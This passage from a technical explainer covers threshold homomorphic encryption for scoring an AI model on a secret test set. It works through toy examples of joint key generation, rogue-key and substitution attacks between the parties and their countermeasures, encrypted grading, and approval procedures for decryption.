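| Round 2: (sᵢ − uᵢ)·778 | 40 | 206 | 246 |

The two second-round sums add up to 536. Anyone who knew that s = 2 could subtract 2·778 and get 4, the square of the key. In the real protocol, each side adds fresh noise to all four of its messages, for the same reason as in a partial decryption.

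A real relinearization key also consists of several ciphertexts. To relinearize a ciphertext, the computing party multiplies part of it by the key. That part's coefficients can be as large as q, so multiplying by them directly would increase the key's noise by up to the same factor. The computing party therefore splits the coefficients into shorter digits and uses a separate encryption of s², scaled to match, for each digit position. A 438-bit modulus with 110-bit digits requires four such encryptions, which the parties generate in the same two rounds.

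### Rotation keys and the cost of setup

A ciphertext can hold the marks for all 1,000 questions, but adding them up requires rotating them so that different marks line up. Each rotation distance needs its own evaluation key, which encrypts a rearranged copy of s. The two sides can make this key jointly in one round, because the rearranged s₁ and the rearranged s₂ add up to the rearranged s. Each side encrypts its own rearranged share using the common a, and the results add up to the rotation key. To total 1,024 positions by repeated doubling, the computing party needs ten rotation keys, for distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512.

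Mouchet and colleagues measured the setup with their Lattigo library, with a server adding up the parts:

| Keys generated | Coefficients and modulus | Traffic per party | Time for 2 parties | Time for 8 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, relinearization and rotation | 8,192; 218 bits | 42.93 MB | 0.59 s | 0.69 s |
| Encryption and relinearization | 16,384; 438 bits | 25.17 MB | 0.18 s | 0.25 s |

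The rotation keys account for about three quarters of the total in the first row. The traffic figures cover both directions and do not depend on the number of parties. The times leave out network delays, which would make up most of the total time in practice. Transferring 43 megabytes takes over three seconds on a 100-megabit line. With 32,768 coefficients and an 880-bit modulus, the traffic without rotation keys rises to 121.8 megabytes per party.

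The parties can use the same keys for any number of computations, but the parameters cap the multiplicative depth, so they have to know roughly what the evaluation will compute before they generate the keys. A deep computation needs far larger keys. Passelègue, in *Concerning Lattice-Based Cryptography, and other matters*, puts a full set of evaluation keys at around 5 to 10 gigabytes.

### Four ways to generate a key

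*PANTHERIA* (Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a submission to the US standards agency NIST, lists four options for key generation, including the trusted dealer and the addition of shares described above.

A third option is the set-up described earlier, in which the parties split their shares by Shamir's method and then add the pieces. It needs private channels and produces a t-of-n key. *Robust Multiparty Computation from RLWE* describes a version for 2t + 1 parties that works even if t of them are malicious, so it needs at least three parties.

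The last option is generic secure multi-party computation, in which the parties jointly run an ordinary key-generation program without any of them seeing the key. The company Zama did this for its blockchain in November 2025, with 13 organisations. Zama reports that the preparatory phase took 54 hours and the key generation took 25 minutes. Each party sent 10.5 terabytes, roughly 245,000 times the traffic in the first row of the table, though Zama used a different scheme, TFHE, with much stronger protection. The protocol would have finished correctly even if up to four of the 13 parties had been offline or malicious.

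That guarantee does not hold for two parties. *Threshold (Fully) Homomorphic Encryption* (Bootland, Cong and colleagues, 2025) documents Zama's protocols, which require that fewer than a third of the parties be malicious. With two parties, this means neither can be malicious. Other multi-party protocols do work with two parties, but either party can stop the protocol by dropping out.

| Option | Who can recover the whole key | Resulting key | Use for an owner and an evaluator |
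|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted dealer | The dealer alone | Like an ordinary key | Only if both would let the dealer read everything |
| Shamir sharing, then addition | Any t holders | Sum of the parties' keys | Only with an arbiter who may overrule a side |
| Addition of shares | All parties together | Sum of the parties' keys | The natural choice for 2-of-2 |
| Generic multi-party computation | Depends on the protocol | Like an ordinary key | Possible, but expensive |

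The difference in the third column matters mainly for bootstrapping. The fastest CKKS bootstrapping uses a sparse key, which may have only 32 non-zero coefficients out of tens of thousands. The sum of many sparse keys is no longer sparse. For 32 parties, Passelègue estimates that throughput would fall by at least 71%. With two parties, the summed key has about 64 non-zero coefficients, so throughput should fall less.

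Min, Hanrot and colleagues (2025) solve this problem without a dealer in *Distributed Key Generation for Efficient Threshold-CKKS*. The parties first generate a summed key as usual. Each party then encrypts random bits under that key, and the program that picks a sparse key runs on the encrypted bits. The program adds the parties' bits modulo 2, so the outcome is random if at least one party's bits are. Finally, each party obtains a share of the sparse key. The variants take two to four rounds, and the four-round version takes 2 seconds of computation on a graphics card for up to 1,024 parties. Evaluations that never bootstrap don't need this procedure.

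### The advantage of publishing last

Everything so far assumes that both sides follow the protocol. When the joint key is just the sum of the parts, a dishonest evaluator can gain sole control of it. The evaluator waits until the owner has published its part, 923, and then picks a complete key of its own, with secret 7 and noise 1, whose public half is 389·7 + 1 = 676 modulo 1024. It publishes 676 − 923 = 777 modulo 1024 as its "part", so the two parts add up to 676. The owner believes this is a joint key, but the evaluator can decrypt everything encrypted under it without the owner's help, including the owner's weights. Cryptographers call this a rogue-key attack.

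The number 777 looks as random as an honest part, so the owner cannot detect the attack by inspecting it. A test decryption may not reveal it either. The true key is 7 and the owner's share is 5, so an honest partial decryption from the evaluator would need the share 2, which the evaluator cannot compute because it doesn't know the 5. But if it sees the owner's partial decryption first, it can send whatever makes the total correct. The test works only if the evaluator must commit to its partial decryption before seeing the owner's. The relinearization rounds have the same weakness, since whoever publishes last can cancel the other side's contribution.

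The simplest remedy is a commitment, in which each side first sends a cryptographic hash of its part, its name and a long random number. Each side reveals its part only after both hashes have arrived, then checks the other's part against its hash. The evaluator therefore has to choose its part before it knows what it would have to cancel.

The other remedy is to require each party to give a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret and a small noise that produce its part of the key. Asharov and colleagues prove that a party held to this requirement gains nothing by going last, provided that those who encrypt under the joint key add some extra noise. The rogue evaluator could not give such a proof for 777, because it would need to know 7 − 5.

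### Malformed parts and a rigged a

A commitment stops a party from choosing its key part in response to the other's, but the part can still be malformed. A party might add far too much noise, by mistake or to make the evaluation fail. In the toy scheme, noise of 40 in a key part already exceeds the limit of 32, so messages can decrypt wrongly. A party could also cheat more subtly by leaving the encryption key intact and corrupting a single rotation key, which would make the total wrong.

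The sides can catch most such faults by testing the keys on made-up data. They encrypt known numbers, multiply some, rotate others by every distance they have a key for, and decrypt the results together. The test should include a dummy evaluation with as many successive multiplications as the real one, because excessive noise may cause errors only near the end. These decryptions use the real shares, so they need noise flooding as a real release does. The tests are safest before anyone encrypts a real question or weight.

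Tests on a few inputs cannot rule out a fault that appears only on others. Zero-knowledge proofs can give stronger assurance by showing that each part has the right form and small noise. The proofs of Asharov and colleagues only guarantee a noise limit larger than the noise an honest party uses, so the parameters have to allow for the larger amount.

The polynomial a can be rigged too. Suppose the evaluator proposes a = 683, which looks harmless, though 3·683 leaves remainder 1 modulo 1024. If the owner's secret is 1 and its noise is 2, its part is 685. The evaluator multiplies this by 3 to get 2055, or 7 modulo 1024, which is the secret plus three times the noise. Dividing 7 by 3 then leaves remainder 1, which is the secret. The same method identifies secrets of 0 and −1, and polynomials allow less obvious versions of it.

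Encryption and decryption work as usual even when a is rigged, so the sides wouldn't notice. They therefore have to make sure nobody can choose a. Each side commits to a random number and then reveals it, and both compute a from the two numbers with a hash function. Mouchet and colleagues use the hash function BLAKE2b to expand a common random string in this way. If a run fails and the sides start again, they should pick new shares and a new a, because repeating a·s₁ + e₁ with the same a and s₁ but fresh noise would let the other side average the noise away.

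### Lost and copied shares

A lost share may go unnoticed until the first release fails, so each side should restore its share from the backup before the evaluation starts and use the restored copy in a test decryption. If custodians hold the share, they should take part in the test.

A copied share is worse, because copying leaves no trace in the ciphertexts or in the decryptions. Each side has to prevent it with ordinary security measures. In Zama's ceremony, for instance, each party encrypted its stored share so that only an enclave running the approved software could decrypt it. All the parties used Amazon's cloud and enclaves, so they also had to rely on Amazon not to collude with them.

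If an outsider may have copied a share, the sides can change both shares without changing the key. They agree on a random number, say 11, which the owner adds to its share and the evaluator subtracts from its own. The shares become 16 and −14, which still add up to 2, but a stolen 5 and the evaluator's new share do not. Both sides must delete their old shares for this to work. Changing the shares does not help if the evaluator stole the owner's share, because the evaluator can keep its old −3 and add it to the stolen 5. The owner then has to assume that the evaluator can read every ciphertext it has obtained.

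### The key ceremony and what the libraries leave out

Organisations that generate an important key together usually do so in a key ceremony, a scripted session that they record. For an owner and an evaluator, it could go as follows:

1. Both sides sign a list of the parameters, the rotation distances and the exact version of the software.
2. They commit to random numbers, reveal them and compute a.
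3. Each side generates its share on its own machine, and both exchange commitments and then key parts. They do the same in every round for the evaluation keys.
4. Each side adds up the parts itself, and they compare hashes of the finished keys.
5. They run the tests, including one with restored backups.
6. Both sides sign the record of all the messages.

The record can be public because the protocol's security already assumes that everyone sees the messages. It can later show who sent what, but it cannot prove that a part was well formed. A side would have to reveal its share to prove that directly.

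OpenFHE and Lattigo both implement addition of shares and the version with Shamir sharing, but Alexandru and colleagues note that current open-source implementations of threshold FHE offer only passive security. The protocols behind Lattigo assume an authenticated channel and a common random string. Users have to provide both, along with the commitments, the tests and safe storage for the shares.

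Two papers present the missing zero-knowledge proofs. *PELTA* (2023) gives a practical way to check the operations of multiparty schemes, and *Practical Zero-Knowledge PIOP for Public Key and Ciphertext Generation*, by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, covers public keys and ciphertexts. Alexandru and colleagues plan to add the second type of proof to key generation.

Until the libraries include such proofs, two sides can use an older technique called cut-and-choose. They run the key generation 100 times, and for each run, each side draws all its random choices from a seed it committed to beforehand. They then pick one run at random to keep and reveal the seeds of the other 99, so that each side can recompute the other's messages and check them. If a side cheats in one run, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the cheated run is the one they keep. At the speeds in the first row of the setup table, this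 would take about a minute of computing and 4.3 gigabytes of traffic per party.

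## Computing an encrypted score

Once the joint key exists, running the model on the questions requires only the evaluation keys, not a key share. The two sides still have to agree how much of the computation to do on encrypted data, because that determines the computing resources needed, how much stays secret, and whether the other side can check the result.

### Three ways to divide the work

Encrypting both the weights and the test set under the joint key keeps the most information secret. Anyone can then compute the encrypted score, even a cloud provider that neither side trusts. If the model owner computes it, the evaluator can check the result by repeating the computation. Homomorphic additions, multiplications and rotations are deterministic, so two runs of the same program on the same ciphertexts give the same score ciphertext, and the two sides only need to compare hashes.

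The computing party needs to know the model's architecture. The ciphertexts are also huge. A CKKS ciphertext with 16,384 coefficients and a 438-bit modulus is about 1.8 megabytes and holds 8,192 numbers, or 219 bytes per number. Encrypting Llama2-7B's weights would increase their size from 14 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight, to about 1.5 terabytes.

The model owner can avoid this by keeping its weights unencrypted on its own machines and running the model on encrypted questions. Xie, Bilenko and Finley (2014) proposed this for medical files in *Crypto-Nets*. The data owner encrypts the files, a third party runs its model on the ciphertexts, and only the data owner can read the prediction. For a jointly controlled score, the evaluator encrypts its questions under the joint key instead of its own.

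Multiplying a ciphertext by a known number only means multiplying both halves by it. No s² term appears, so there is nothing to relinearize, and the noise grows less. A ciphertext with message 3 and noise 5, multiplied by a known 4, has message 12 and noise 20, whereas multiplying two ciphertexts gave a noise of about 29 for the same product. (The nonlinear steps between a network's layers still multiply ciphertexts by each other.)

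*Scalable privacy-preserving cancer type prediction with homomorphic encryption* (2022) applies this to a matrix of encrypted patient data. The server converts its weights to integers with 14 bits of precision, packs several into one polynomial, multiplies the encrypted matrix by them and adds the unencrypted biases. The results are larger than the integers one ciphertext can hold, so the server computes everything twice, modulo two smaller numbers. The two remainders together determine the full result, just as the remainders modulo 7 and 11 determine a number below 77.

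If the owner computes with plaintext weights, it can keep even the architecture secret, apart from what the depth and the choice of rotation keys suggest. But the evaluator cannot repeat the computation without the weights. The owner could run a better model than the one it agreed to submit, or run no model and encrypt a made-up score, such as 950, under the joint public key. The evaluator therefore needs separate evidence that the owner computed the score correctly. The noise in the score ciphertext also depends on the weights, so decryption has to hide it.

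The arrangement that needs the least computation runs the model outside the encrypted computation, for instance in an enclave, and uses the joint key only for the grades. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, suggests this split for language models that score grant applications, with an enclave for the model and multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption for adding up the scores. Bicakci considers homomorphic encryption several orders of magnitude too slow for such models, which is a sound reason for the split, but the suggestion is a single sentence with no design.

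If the enclave also has the answer key, it can do the grading too and encrypt the total under the joint public key before sending it out. Each side then keeps its veto over the score without anyone having to compute on ciphertexts. Encrypted grading is worth the extra work if the evaluator wants to keep its answer key out of the enclave, or if the marks come from several places. *A multiparty homomorphic encryption approach to confidential federated Kaplan–Meier survival analysis* (Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård, 2026) describes a medical system that combines data from several sites. Each site counts its patients and their deaths over time and encrypts the counts under threshold CKKS. A coordinator adds the ciphertexts, and a committee of key holders decrypts only the totals.

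| | Weights and test both encrypted | Plaintext weights, encrypted test | Encrypted grading only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest, since every layer multiplies ciphertexts by ciphertexts | Lower, since the weights are ordinary numbers | Small |
| Secrecy of the weights | Protected by the joint key | They stay on the owner's machines | Depends on the enclave |
| Secrecy of the questions | Protected by the joint key | Protected by the joint key | Depends on the enclave |
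| How the other side can check | Repeat the whole computation | Only with a proof of correct computation | Verify the attestation and repeat the grading |

For a small network, any of the three is feasible. For a large language model, only encrypted grading looks realistic at present.

### Comparing answers with the key

Let the 1,000 questions be multiple choice, with options numbered 0 to 3. For each question, the circuit has to turn the model's encrypted answer x and the encrypted correct answer y into a mark. In BFV, it can take the difference d = x − y and compute

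(1 − d²)(4 − d²)(9 − d²)

This product is 36 if the answers match. Otherwise d is ±1, ±2 or ±3, so one of the factors is zero and so is the product. The computation takes three successive multiplications, and it marks every question at once because each operation acts on all the slots of a ciphertext. Dividing by 36 can wait until after decryption. With 731 right answers, the total is 26,316, well below 65,537, a common choice for the number at which BFV's messages wrap round.

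A different encoding needs only one multiplication. The evaluator writes option 2 as 0, 0, 1, 0, with one slot per option, and the model's choice has the same form. Multiplying the two slot by slot leaves a single 1 if they match and only zeros otherwise. The test then fills 4,000 slots, and the sum of the products is the score.

TFHE can test for equality with a lookup table that contains 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. Each lookup is also a bootstrapping, so depth is not a concern. But TFHE usually works on one small number at a time, while BFV and CKKS handle thousands. *SoK* (2025), a survey of what homomorphic encryption can compute for AI, describes ordering larger encrypted integers by splitting them into digits, comparing each pair of digits with a polynomial, and combining the results from the leading digit down.

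### Why comparing real numbers is expensive

A model outputs a real number for each option, perhaps 2.31 for option 1 and 2.29 for option 2, and its answer is the option with the largest number. If these numbers are encrypted, the circuit has to find the largest without decrypting any of them.

CKKS only adds and multiplies, so it can only compute polynomials. Comparing two numbers requires the sign of their difference, but the sign function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, which no polynomial can do. Implementations usually approximate the sign with a polynomial on inputs between −1 and 1, excluding a small gap around zero where, as *SoK* notes, the approximation is never accurate.

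A simple polynomial that does this is f(x) = (3x − x³)/2, which moves positive inputs below 1 towards 1 and negative inputs above −1 towards −1. For a difference of 0.1, applying f repeatedly gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998. According to *Fast and Accurate Homomorphic Softmax Evaluation* (2024), a polynomial of degree d uses log₂(d + 1) levels, rounded up, where a level is one unit of multiplicative depth. Each application of f therefore uses two levels, and the eight applications use 16. A difference of 0.01 needs six more applications, for a total of 28 levels. A difference of exactly zero stays at zero.

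Most of the computation moves the value away from zero, after which the error shrinks very quickly. *Encrypted Fixed-Point Multiplication in Quasilinear Complexity* (2026) states that for inputs of size 1/2 to 3/2, the depth grows only logarithmically with the number of correct bits. Higher-degree polynomials also do better than f. *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS* (2024) uses Chebyshev polynomials, which take roughly √d multiplications for degree d, but closer values still require a higher degree.

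The model can also run in CKKS, with a switch to TFHE for the comparison. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) tests whether an encrypted signal has reached a limit this way, converting the CKKS ciphertext to TFHE's smaller modulus and extracting the sign there. With a split key this would take custom work, because OpenFHE and Lattigo support joint keys for BFV, BGV and CKKS, but Alexandru and colleagues mention only an early OpenFHE prototype for FHEW, a close relative of TFHE.

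None of this is necessary if an enclave runs the model, because the enclave can read the four numbers directly, select the largest and encrypt the choice in the one-slot-per-option form.

### Dividing by a secret number

Turning a total of 731 into 73.1% requires no encrypted division, because both sides know there are 1,000 questions and the recipient can divide after decryption. The recipient can also round a CKKS result such as 730.9997, but the extra decimals contain information about the noise, and later decryption steps have to account for that.

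Some scores have a secret denominator, however. One is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Its denominator is the number of positive examples times the number of negative ones. Baykara, Ünal and Akgün (2024), in *FHAUC*, compute it for federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data:

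1. Each party runs the shared model on its own test data, unencrypted. At each of an agreed set of decision thresholds, it counts its true and false positives.
2. It encrypts figures derived from these counts with CKKS and sends them to an aggregator.
3. The aggregator adds the ciphertexts and computes an encrypted numerator and denominator.
4. It picks random numbers c and d, and returns encryptions of numerator·d + denominator·c and of denominator·d, together with the ratio c/d.
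5. The parties decrypt both, divide one by the other and subtract c/d.

With a numerator of 3, a denominator of 4, c = 5 and d = 2, the parties decrypt 26 and 8. Dividing gives 3.25, and subtracting c/d, which is 2.5, leaves the correct ratio of 0.75. The c adds little protection because anyone who knows c/d can use it to recover numerator·d, here 6, so only d conceals the size of the two numbers.

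On 458,407 samples from the Criteo advertising dataset, with 15 parties and 100 thresholds, the method computed an AUC of 0.74538, compared with 0.74542 from standard software. With 100 parties, it took 0.68 seconds on one processor core, regardless of the amount of data, because the parties encrypt only counts. An earlier method based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts, gave impossible results on small test sets. On 100 samples, its average AUC had values such as 112.9, although an AUC cannot exceed 1.

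Baykara and colleagues also describe a version for a dishonest aggregator. The parties run the whole computation twice with different secret masks and accept the result only if both runs agree, which roughly doubles the time. Neither version gives joint control, because one party generates a single private key and sends the full key to all the others. Any party can therefore decrypt any ciphertext it obtains. The arithmetic doesn't depend on using a single shared key, so a joint key could replace it.

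### What the other slots give away

According to *HADES* (2026), a CKKS ciphertext has half as many slots as coefficients, so 16,384 coefficients provide 8,192 slots. The score needs only one slot, but decryption reveals all of them, and summing by rotation leaves values in the others.

Eight slots and a test of four questions are enough to show this. The circuit adds to the marks a copy rotated by one place, then adds to the result a copy rotated by two:

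| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After rotating by 1 and adding | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After rotating by 2 and adding | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After masking | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slot 1 contains the correct total, 3. But if the key holders decrypt before masking, anyone who sees the slots can subtract each from the one before it. The differences 3 − 2, 2 − 2, 2 − 1 and 1 − 0 are 1, 0, 1 and 1, which are the four marks. The evaluator would learn which questions the model gets wrong, although the two sides had agreed to release only the total.

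The computing party masks the other slots by multiplying the ciphertext by the unencrypted list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which uses one level. In CKKS the masked slots are close to zero but not exactly zero, so the flooding noise must be large enough to cover the values left in them.

The circuit can avoid the extra level by continuing to double the rotation distance. Rotating the third row by 4 and adding gives 3 in every slot, so the slots contain only the total. With 8,192 slots, this takes 13 rotations instead of ten, and it needs three more rotation keys. Every unused slot must also start at zero, because anything in it is added to the total.

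The masking gives no protection if the computing party omits it or fills the spare slots with other data, such as the owner's weights. The key holders therefore have to check every slot before release.

### Releasing only a pass or a fail

An exact score on a 1,000-question test has 1,001 possible values, so it reveals up to about 10 bits. If the sides need to know only whether the model reaches an agreed limit, the circuit can output a single bit. This helps most when an owner submits many versions of its model, because exact scores would show the owner every change in the number of correct answers, while most small changes would not alter a pass-or-fail result.

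The limit has to be fixed in advance, though. If one side can choose a new limit for each release, it can try 500, then 250 or 750, and so on, and find the exact score in at most ten releases.

With a limit of 700, the circuit subtracts 699.5 from the total so that the result is never zero, then divides by 1,000. A total of exactly 700 gives 0.0005. It takes 21 applications of the polynomial f, or 42 levels, to bring this up to 0.998. 42 levels is a lot, but the circuit makes this comparison only once for the whole test.

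The approximation can also reveal the exact total. After 21 applications, a total of 701 or more gives 1 to at least 15 decimal places, so a recipient who sees 0.998 knows that the total was exactly 700. Two more applications shrink the gap from 1 to less than a billionth, which flooding noise can easily hide.

BFV avoids the problem because a polynomial of degree 1,000 can output exactly 1 for every total from 700 to 1,000 and exactly 0 for every lower total. Evaluating the polynomial takes ten levels.

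Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, also aim for a one-bit result. One company has a model, and another offers it more labelled training data, such as malware samples sorted by type. Before signing a contract, both want to learn only whether the extra data would reduce the model's errors on the first company's test set. The samples are public, so the supplier encrypts only its secret labels, using TFHE under its own key.

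Most of the training then runs unencrypted. The company needs the labels only to work out how to adjust the last layer, a step that multiplies the labels by known numbers and adds up the products. The company does this on the encrypted labels, adds noise that the supplier has encrypted to protect individual labels, and then adds a random number to hide the result from the supplier. The supplier decrypts the hidden result and sends it back, and the company subtracts the random number and continues training.

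On Drebin, a dataset of 16,680 Android malware records, the company's model was 85.7% accurate using only its own data and 94.7% accurate with unrestricted use of both datasets. With one of the stronger noise settings, the protocol reached 88.6%. Asghar and colleagues consider this ideal for the supplier, because the company learns that the data helps but doesn't get most of the benefit until there is a contract.

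A run on the Iris dataset, which has only 150 records, took about 70 minutes. The supplier spent 59 of those minutes encrypting lists of noise that it could have prepared beforehand. The remaining time is about 150 seconds in the paper's text but about 11 minutes in its results table.

The protocol reveals more than one bit. The company receives noisy training data in every round and ends up with a noisy version of the improved model, which it can test as it likes. The abstract describes the output as the accuracy of the updated model. The protocol also has only passive security, and the supplier holds the whole key. On Drebin, the supplier decrypts about 2,300 times in one run (46 batches in each of 50 passes through the data), which is too many for anyone to approve each one by hand.

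### Refreshing a ciphertext together

Key holders can also reduce ciphertext noise by decrypting a masked value partway through a computation. A deep model uses up the ciphertext's levels long before it produces a score. Ordinary bootstrapping restores them without any key shares, but it is usually the most computationally intensive step. In interactive bootstrapping, the key holders restore the levels together with much less computation.

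In BFV, the masks make this easy to follow. Say a noisy ciphertext contains 11, and messages wrap round at 16:

1. The owner draws a random mask of 9 and the evaluator one of 14.
2. Each subtracts its mask from the message as part of its partial decryption. Combining these opens 11 − 9 − 14, which is 4 modulo 16.
3. Each side encrypts its own mask afresh under the joint key.
4. The computing party adds 4 to the two fresh ciphertexts. The sum contains 4 + 9 + 14 = 27, which is 11 modulo 16, and has only fresh noise.

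Everyone may see the 4, because any message from 0 to 15 could have produced it. In practice, each holder sends its partial decryption and its encrypted mask together. OpenFHE's *Class MultipartyCKKSRNS* includes a function that generates a common random polynomial for this exchange, which is needed for the same reason that joint key generation needs a common *a*.

CKKS masks must be much larger. In *Distributed / Multiparty Bootstrapping*, a thread on OpenFHE's forum, a member of the team behind the BFV protocol explained that CKKS messages are real numbers rather than numbers modulo 16, so the masks have to cancel without wrapping around, and a mask hides a message only if it is far larger than the message. *POSEIDON* (2020), which describes a system for training neural networks on several parties' data, gives an example with ten parties in which messages of up to 55 bits and a security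 margin of 128 bits require masks of 183 bits. The ciphertext modulus must be large enough to hold the sum of 11 numbers of that size, so with 60 bits per level, the parties have to refresh the ciphertext while 240 bits of the modulus remain.

Interactive bootstrapping therefore uses about three levels. *Encrypted Distributed Lasso for Sparse Data Predictive Control* (2021) reports that ordinary bootstrapping needs ten extra levels, which slow every other operation. Each interactive refresh requires a round of communication, so the holders must stay online. In *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning models on several parties' data, every client must contribute to a refresh.

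### The two-party variant

Alexandru and colleagues also list a more efficient method for two parties, based on distributed rounding. An example with small numbers shows why two parties have an advantage. With q = 1024 and shares of 5 and −3, a ciphertext with a = 301 and b = 614 contains 12. The owner computes 614 − 301·5, or 133 modulo 1024, and the evaluator computes 301·3 = 903. These add up to 1036, which is 1024 too large. If the evaluator uses 903 − 1024 = −121 instead, the two parts add up to 12 without wrapping. Each side can then encrypt its part under a larger modulus, and the sum is a refreshed ciphertext of 12.

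The parts look random and are never sent unencrypted, so they serve the same purpose as the large masks. With two parties, the correction is almost always exactly one q if the message is tiny compared with q. With three or more, it could be one q or several, and no party could tell which.

In another forum thread, *ThFHE is there any new resource?*, an OpenFHE developer says the two-party variant suits cases where one party does most of the computing. According to the thread, OpenFHE did not yet offer this variant, but in January 2026 Alexandru and colleagues listed both methods as available for BFV and CKKS. If a separate server does all the computing and the key holders only generate keys and decrypt, the developer recommends ordinary bootstrapping with larger parameters.

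### Why a refresh needs approval

Letting a program answer every refresh request automatically is risky, even though a refresh reveals no score if everyone follows the protocol. Each holder applies its key share to a ciphertext that the computing party has chosen. If the masks are too small, or faulty software repeats one, the exchange can reveal the value inside. The program also needs constant access to the share, which would otherwise stay locked away until the release.

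A dishonest holder can also change the value. If the owner subtracts a mask of 9 but encrypts 10, the refreshed ciphertext contains 12 instead of 11, and the evaluator sees only random numbers either way. If the owner does this to a total just before release, the released score counts one extra correct answer.

The sides should therefore treat each refresh as a use of the key. Approving thousands of refreshes one by one is impractical, but the sides can agree beforehand on the program, where it refreshes and how many times in total. Each holder's software can then refuse anything else. When both inputs are encrypted, a holder can recompute the ciphertext up to each refresh and check that it matches. With plaintext weights, the evaluator cannot make this check and would apply its key share to whatever the owner sends.

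Grading alone needs no refresh, because the parties can choose a modulus large enough for the whole circuit. Marking with the degree-six polynomial, adding up the marks and masking take about four levels, and the pass-or-fail test in BFV adds ten. The parties then use their shares only once, to release the score.

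## Checking, approving and delivering a score

Ciphertexts look random whatever they contain, so a key holder cannot tell from a ciphertext whether it holds a score, a test question or a model weight. A key share works equally well on all of them. A dishonest computing party can therefore ask key holders to help decrypt a score and submit something else.

In the running example, with q = 1024, Δ = 64 and the joint key s = 2, the true score ciphertext is (301, 285), which encrypts 11 out of 15. The evaluator has also encrypted the correct answer to its first question, option 2, as (210, 549). To learn that answer, the owner adds the joint public key (389, 781), which is an encryption of zero, to the answer's ciphertext. The result, (599, 306), still encrypts 2, but the evaluator can no longer recognise it as its own ciphertext. The owner then adds 8·64 to the second half and asks the evaluator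 to help decrypt (599, 818). Decryption gives 10, a believable score out of 15, and the owner subtracts 8 to get the answer.

Substitution can also expose the key. The ciphertext (960, 0) decrypts to 2, the joint key, because 0 − 960·2 is 128 modulo 1024, or 64·2. The owner subtracts its own share, 5, to get the evaluator's share, −3, and can then decrypt everything alone. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) describes an attack of this kind on an early scheme called BV. A careful key holder would notice the zero, but adding the public key turns the ciphertext into (325, 781), which looks like any other. The evaluation keys can also be used this way, since they are public and encrypt functions of the secret key.

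### The approval procedure

Before using its share, each key holder has to establish where the ciphertext came from. An approval could go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the program, its parameters, the library version, the input ciphertexts, the form of the score and the recipient.
2. They record a hash of each item and sign the list before anyone computes the score.
3. When the score ciphertext arrives, each key holder checks that the agreed program produced it from the listed inputs.
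4. Each key holder checks the release ledger, a signed list of every earlier use of the joint key.
5. Each key holder enters the new release in the ledger, computes its partial decryption, adds noise and sends it to the agreed recipient.

Signing the hashes first fixes the model and the test before either side knows the score. Bucknall and colleagues note that an owner may have a commercial incentive to submit a different version of its model from the one it sells. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about the model. A hash of the encrypted weights can serve as this identifier as long as the owner keeps using the same ciphertexts, because encrypting the same weights again produces a different hash. The hash does not show that customers get the version that was tested.

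Each ledger entry includes a hash of the previous entry, and both sides keep a copy, so neither can delete a release from the record without the other noticing. The ledger should also list test decryptions and refreshes. If a message gets lost, the key holder resends the partial decryption it stored, because a new one with fresh noise would help the other side average the noise away. The number of releases determines how much flooding noise each release needs.

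The software that holds the share should refuse any ciphertext without a signed request. Zama's *fhevm coprocessor* describes a similar rule for the company's blockchain system, where someone must explicitly allow a value to be decrypted. If several custodians hold a side's share, each should run the checks on a separate machine. Otherwise an attacker who controls the one shared machine can get every custodian's approval.

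### Repeating the computation

If both the weights and the test are encrypted, the evaluator can check the score ciphertext by recomputing it and comparing hashes, because homomorphic evaluation is deterministic. In the example, the evaluator runs the agreed program, gets (301, 285), sees that its hash differs from the hash of (599, 818), and refuses to decrypt.

Zama's system relies on the same property. Several machines called coprocessors carry out each homomorphic computation independently, and a reply in the forum thread *How do coprocessors achieve consensus?* confirms that the computation is deterministic. According to Zama's *Coprocessor*, each machine attaches a hash and a signature to its result, and the system accepts a result only if a majority of the machines agree on it. The machines' operators deposit tokens, which they can lose if they are caught cheating.

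Two parties cannot settle a disagreement by majority. If their hashes differ, both should withhold their partial decryptions and look for the first step where their results diverge. They can also ask an outsider to run the program a third time, because the run requires no secrets. Mouchet and colleagues call publishing the complete record a trivial proof of correct evaluation, though it may be too large for some applications.

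Not every mismatch means that somebody cheated:

- CKKS turns real constants into polynomials with floating-point arithmetic, and two processors may round the last digit differently. The sides can avoid this by encoding the constants once and listing them among the inputs.
- Two library versions may relinearize or rescale at different points, which changes the ciphertext but hardly affects the message.
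- A program that encrypts a constant while it runs draws new random numbers each time. It should use a ciphertext that the sides have prepared in advance.

The number of processor threads should make no difference, because sums modulo q are exact in any order.

The check takes as much computation as the original run. The evaluator could save time by asking for the ciphertexts after each of, say, 100 stages and repeating only ten chosen at random. But a single false stage is enough to substitute a test question for the score, and the evaluator would catch it only 10% of the time. Since homomorphic evaluation is currently practical only for small models, a side that can run the computation once can usually repeat all of it for the full check.

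Matching hashes prove that the score came from the listed ciphertexts, but not that those ciphertexts contain the correct data. The owner may have encrypted a different model, or the evaluator may have made mistakes in its answer key. Viand and colleagues warn that an input with too much noise can make the result decrypt to an essentially random value, which the recipient may not notice. Checking that the result is within the valid score range can catch most of these errors. For example, if valid scores run from 0 to 1,000 and messages wrap round at 65,537, only about 1.5% of random values would pass.

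### When the weights are not encrypted

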